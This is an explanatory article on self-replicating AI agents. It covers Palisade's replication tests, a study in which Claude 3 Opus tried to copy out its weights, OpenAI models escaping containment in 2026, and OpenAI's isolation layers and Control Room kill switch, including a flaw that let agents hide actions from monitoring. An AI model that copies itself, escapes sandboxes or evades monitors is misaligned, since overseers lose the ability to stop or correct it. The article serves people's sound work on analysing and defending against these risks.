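The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model ran across 15 TV boxes. Critics object that the model in control, GLM-5.2, ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication. The objection is fair because a worm without outside help has to run on the devices it infects, and GLM-5.2 is far too large for a TV box.

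### Whether the risk is near

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks people may soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the models to do much worse on a company network with even moderate monitoring, and says that sending 100 GB to each newly hacked machine would be very easy to notice. Another independent expert, Michał Woźniak, called the research interesting but no cause for serious concern, according to Večernji list's *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*.

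O'Reilly's point about size is convincing for large models in well-run companies, but it is weaker for a 14 GB file on a home network, where nobody is watching the traffic. Large transfers of weights are routine even in a data center. Some of Palisade's agents also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without being told to, and that traffic would look like an ordinary download.

The disagreement is partly about who would start the spread. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves. They cite an earlier experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, but only after training on documents that said it would be retrained to help with harmful requests. In the control group, the rate was 0.5 percent. A criminal can launch a worm even if the model has no motivation of its own, so deliberate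 misuse seems the more immediate risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists it as a research topic that doesn't yet meet the criteria for a tracked risk. OpenAI made that decision before the release of any of the Claude or GPT models that Palisade tested. In 2026, Anthropic removed self-replication from the abilities that trigger its AI Safety Level 3 protections.

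### OpenAI's pause

It is easiest to stop an agent from spreading before it leaves its developer's machines, but OpenAI failed twice to contain its models in 2026. In July, models in an internal test escaped through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot.

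OpenAI's monitoring system detected the September incident, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff had to shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Palisade's agent took only slightly longer than that to copy itself to three machines.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had teams of AI agents attack its defenses, and the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection, such as logging and authentication. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

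OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes the new arrangement. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside three layers of isolation:

- a sandbox, which restricts what the model may do
- a virtual machine, which separates the model's work from the underlying computer
- network barriers, which cut the whole group of servers off from the internet

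Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get out. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

The company also built a central system for stopping models, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Before a model generates output, the software running it checks whether its job still has permission. Staff can therefore stop a job without relying on the model or the research program to follow a stop command, and output also stops if Control Room fails. A halt takes at most 35 seconds from the decision to intervene. In September, much of the delay came before that decision, because the failed automatic stop left staff unsure whether the run should have ended.

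Control Room can't stop a copy running on someone else's computer, because that copy would never request its permission. The internet ban also applies only during training. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the internet, company chats and code, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring and on the model's own behavior. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

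### How fast defenders would have to work

Once an agent is spreading, defenders can stop its growth without finding every copy at once. They have to remove copies faster than the remaining ones make new ones. If the number of copies would double every *T* days without any removals, and copies spread and disappear at steady rates, the number shrinks when

average life of a copy < *T* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *T*

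Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a model spreading across household devices to double in days. If it doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove copies within 4.3 days on average to stop the number from growing. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would be too slow.

Copies spread much faster in a simulator that Palisade built, where Claude Opus made 13,000 copies in 12 hours. At that rate, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes, so defenders would have to shut copies down within an average of about 76 minutes to stop the growth. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weak targets, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

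### Cleaning up after Conficker

Conficker, a computer worm that appeared in 2008, turned off Windows updates and antivirus programs. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that, by some estimates, the worm infected 15 million computers at its peak. Security companies, universities and others formed a working group to fight it.

Computers infected with the Conficker worm looked for new instructions at a changing list of internet addresses, so the Conficker Working Group blocked those addresses. This kept the worm's author from taking control of the machines but did not remove the worm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*.

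Defenders also redirected the worm's traffic to their own servers, which let researchers count the infected machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, although the attackers had long since given up. They found that national cleanup campaigns had made no visible difference. If the estimate of 15 million is right, the number of infections had fallen by about 93 percent, halving roughly every year and a half.

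A worm that carried its own AI model would lack Conficker's main weakness, because it could choose targets and adapt without instructions from its author. Blocking a list of addresses might therefore not stop it. If it downloaded its weights from a public site, the site could block those downloads, but copies could still pass the weights to each other. However, more owners would notice the worm, because a running model uses gigabytes of memory and a lot of processing power, while Conficker was a small program that could sit unnoticed on an old PC for years.

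### RAND's last resorts

If a rogue AI had already spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider drastic measures. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines three that a country could in principle take quickly and without other countries' consent. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the paper found that none was reliable and all carried large risks.

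| Option | Intended effect | Main obstacle | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | An electromagnetic pulse disables power grids and computers | Shielded or distant machines keep working | Long power cuts for hospitals and water systems, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | Copies can't spread or coordinate | Thousands of separate companies and governments run the networks | Loss of payments, communications and many emergency services |
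| Specialized AI that hunts the rogue AI | The hunting program finds and disables copies | It has to reach the same machines and outperform the rogue AI | Damage to innocent people's computers, or a second AI out of control |

An internet shutdown would give defenders time, but the copies would remain on disk and could resume when connections returned. It would also make it harder for defenders to share fixes. Software that hunts for the copies is the least destructive option if it works, and governments could test it in advance on isolated networks.

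A government's response would also depend on the model's size. If each copy needed thirteen or more advanced chips, governments could first order cloud providers to switch off suspicious servers. They would be more likely to consider the drastic options, such as an electromagnetic pulse, against a small model hidden in millions of homes, although the pulse would destroy the owners' devices along with the copies.

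Governments would also have to work out who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They considered it key to establish who was behind the attack before deciding on an international response. An agent that escaped by accident could look much like one that a foreign government had released, and retaliating for an accident could start a conflict while the copies kept spreading.
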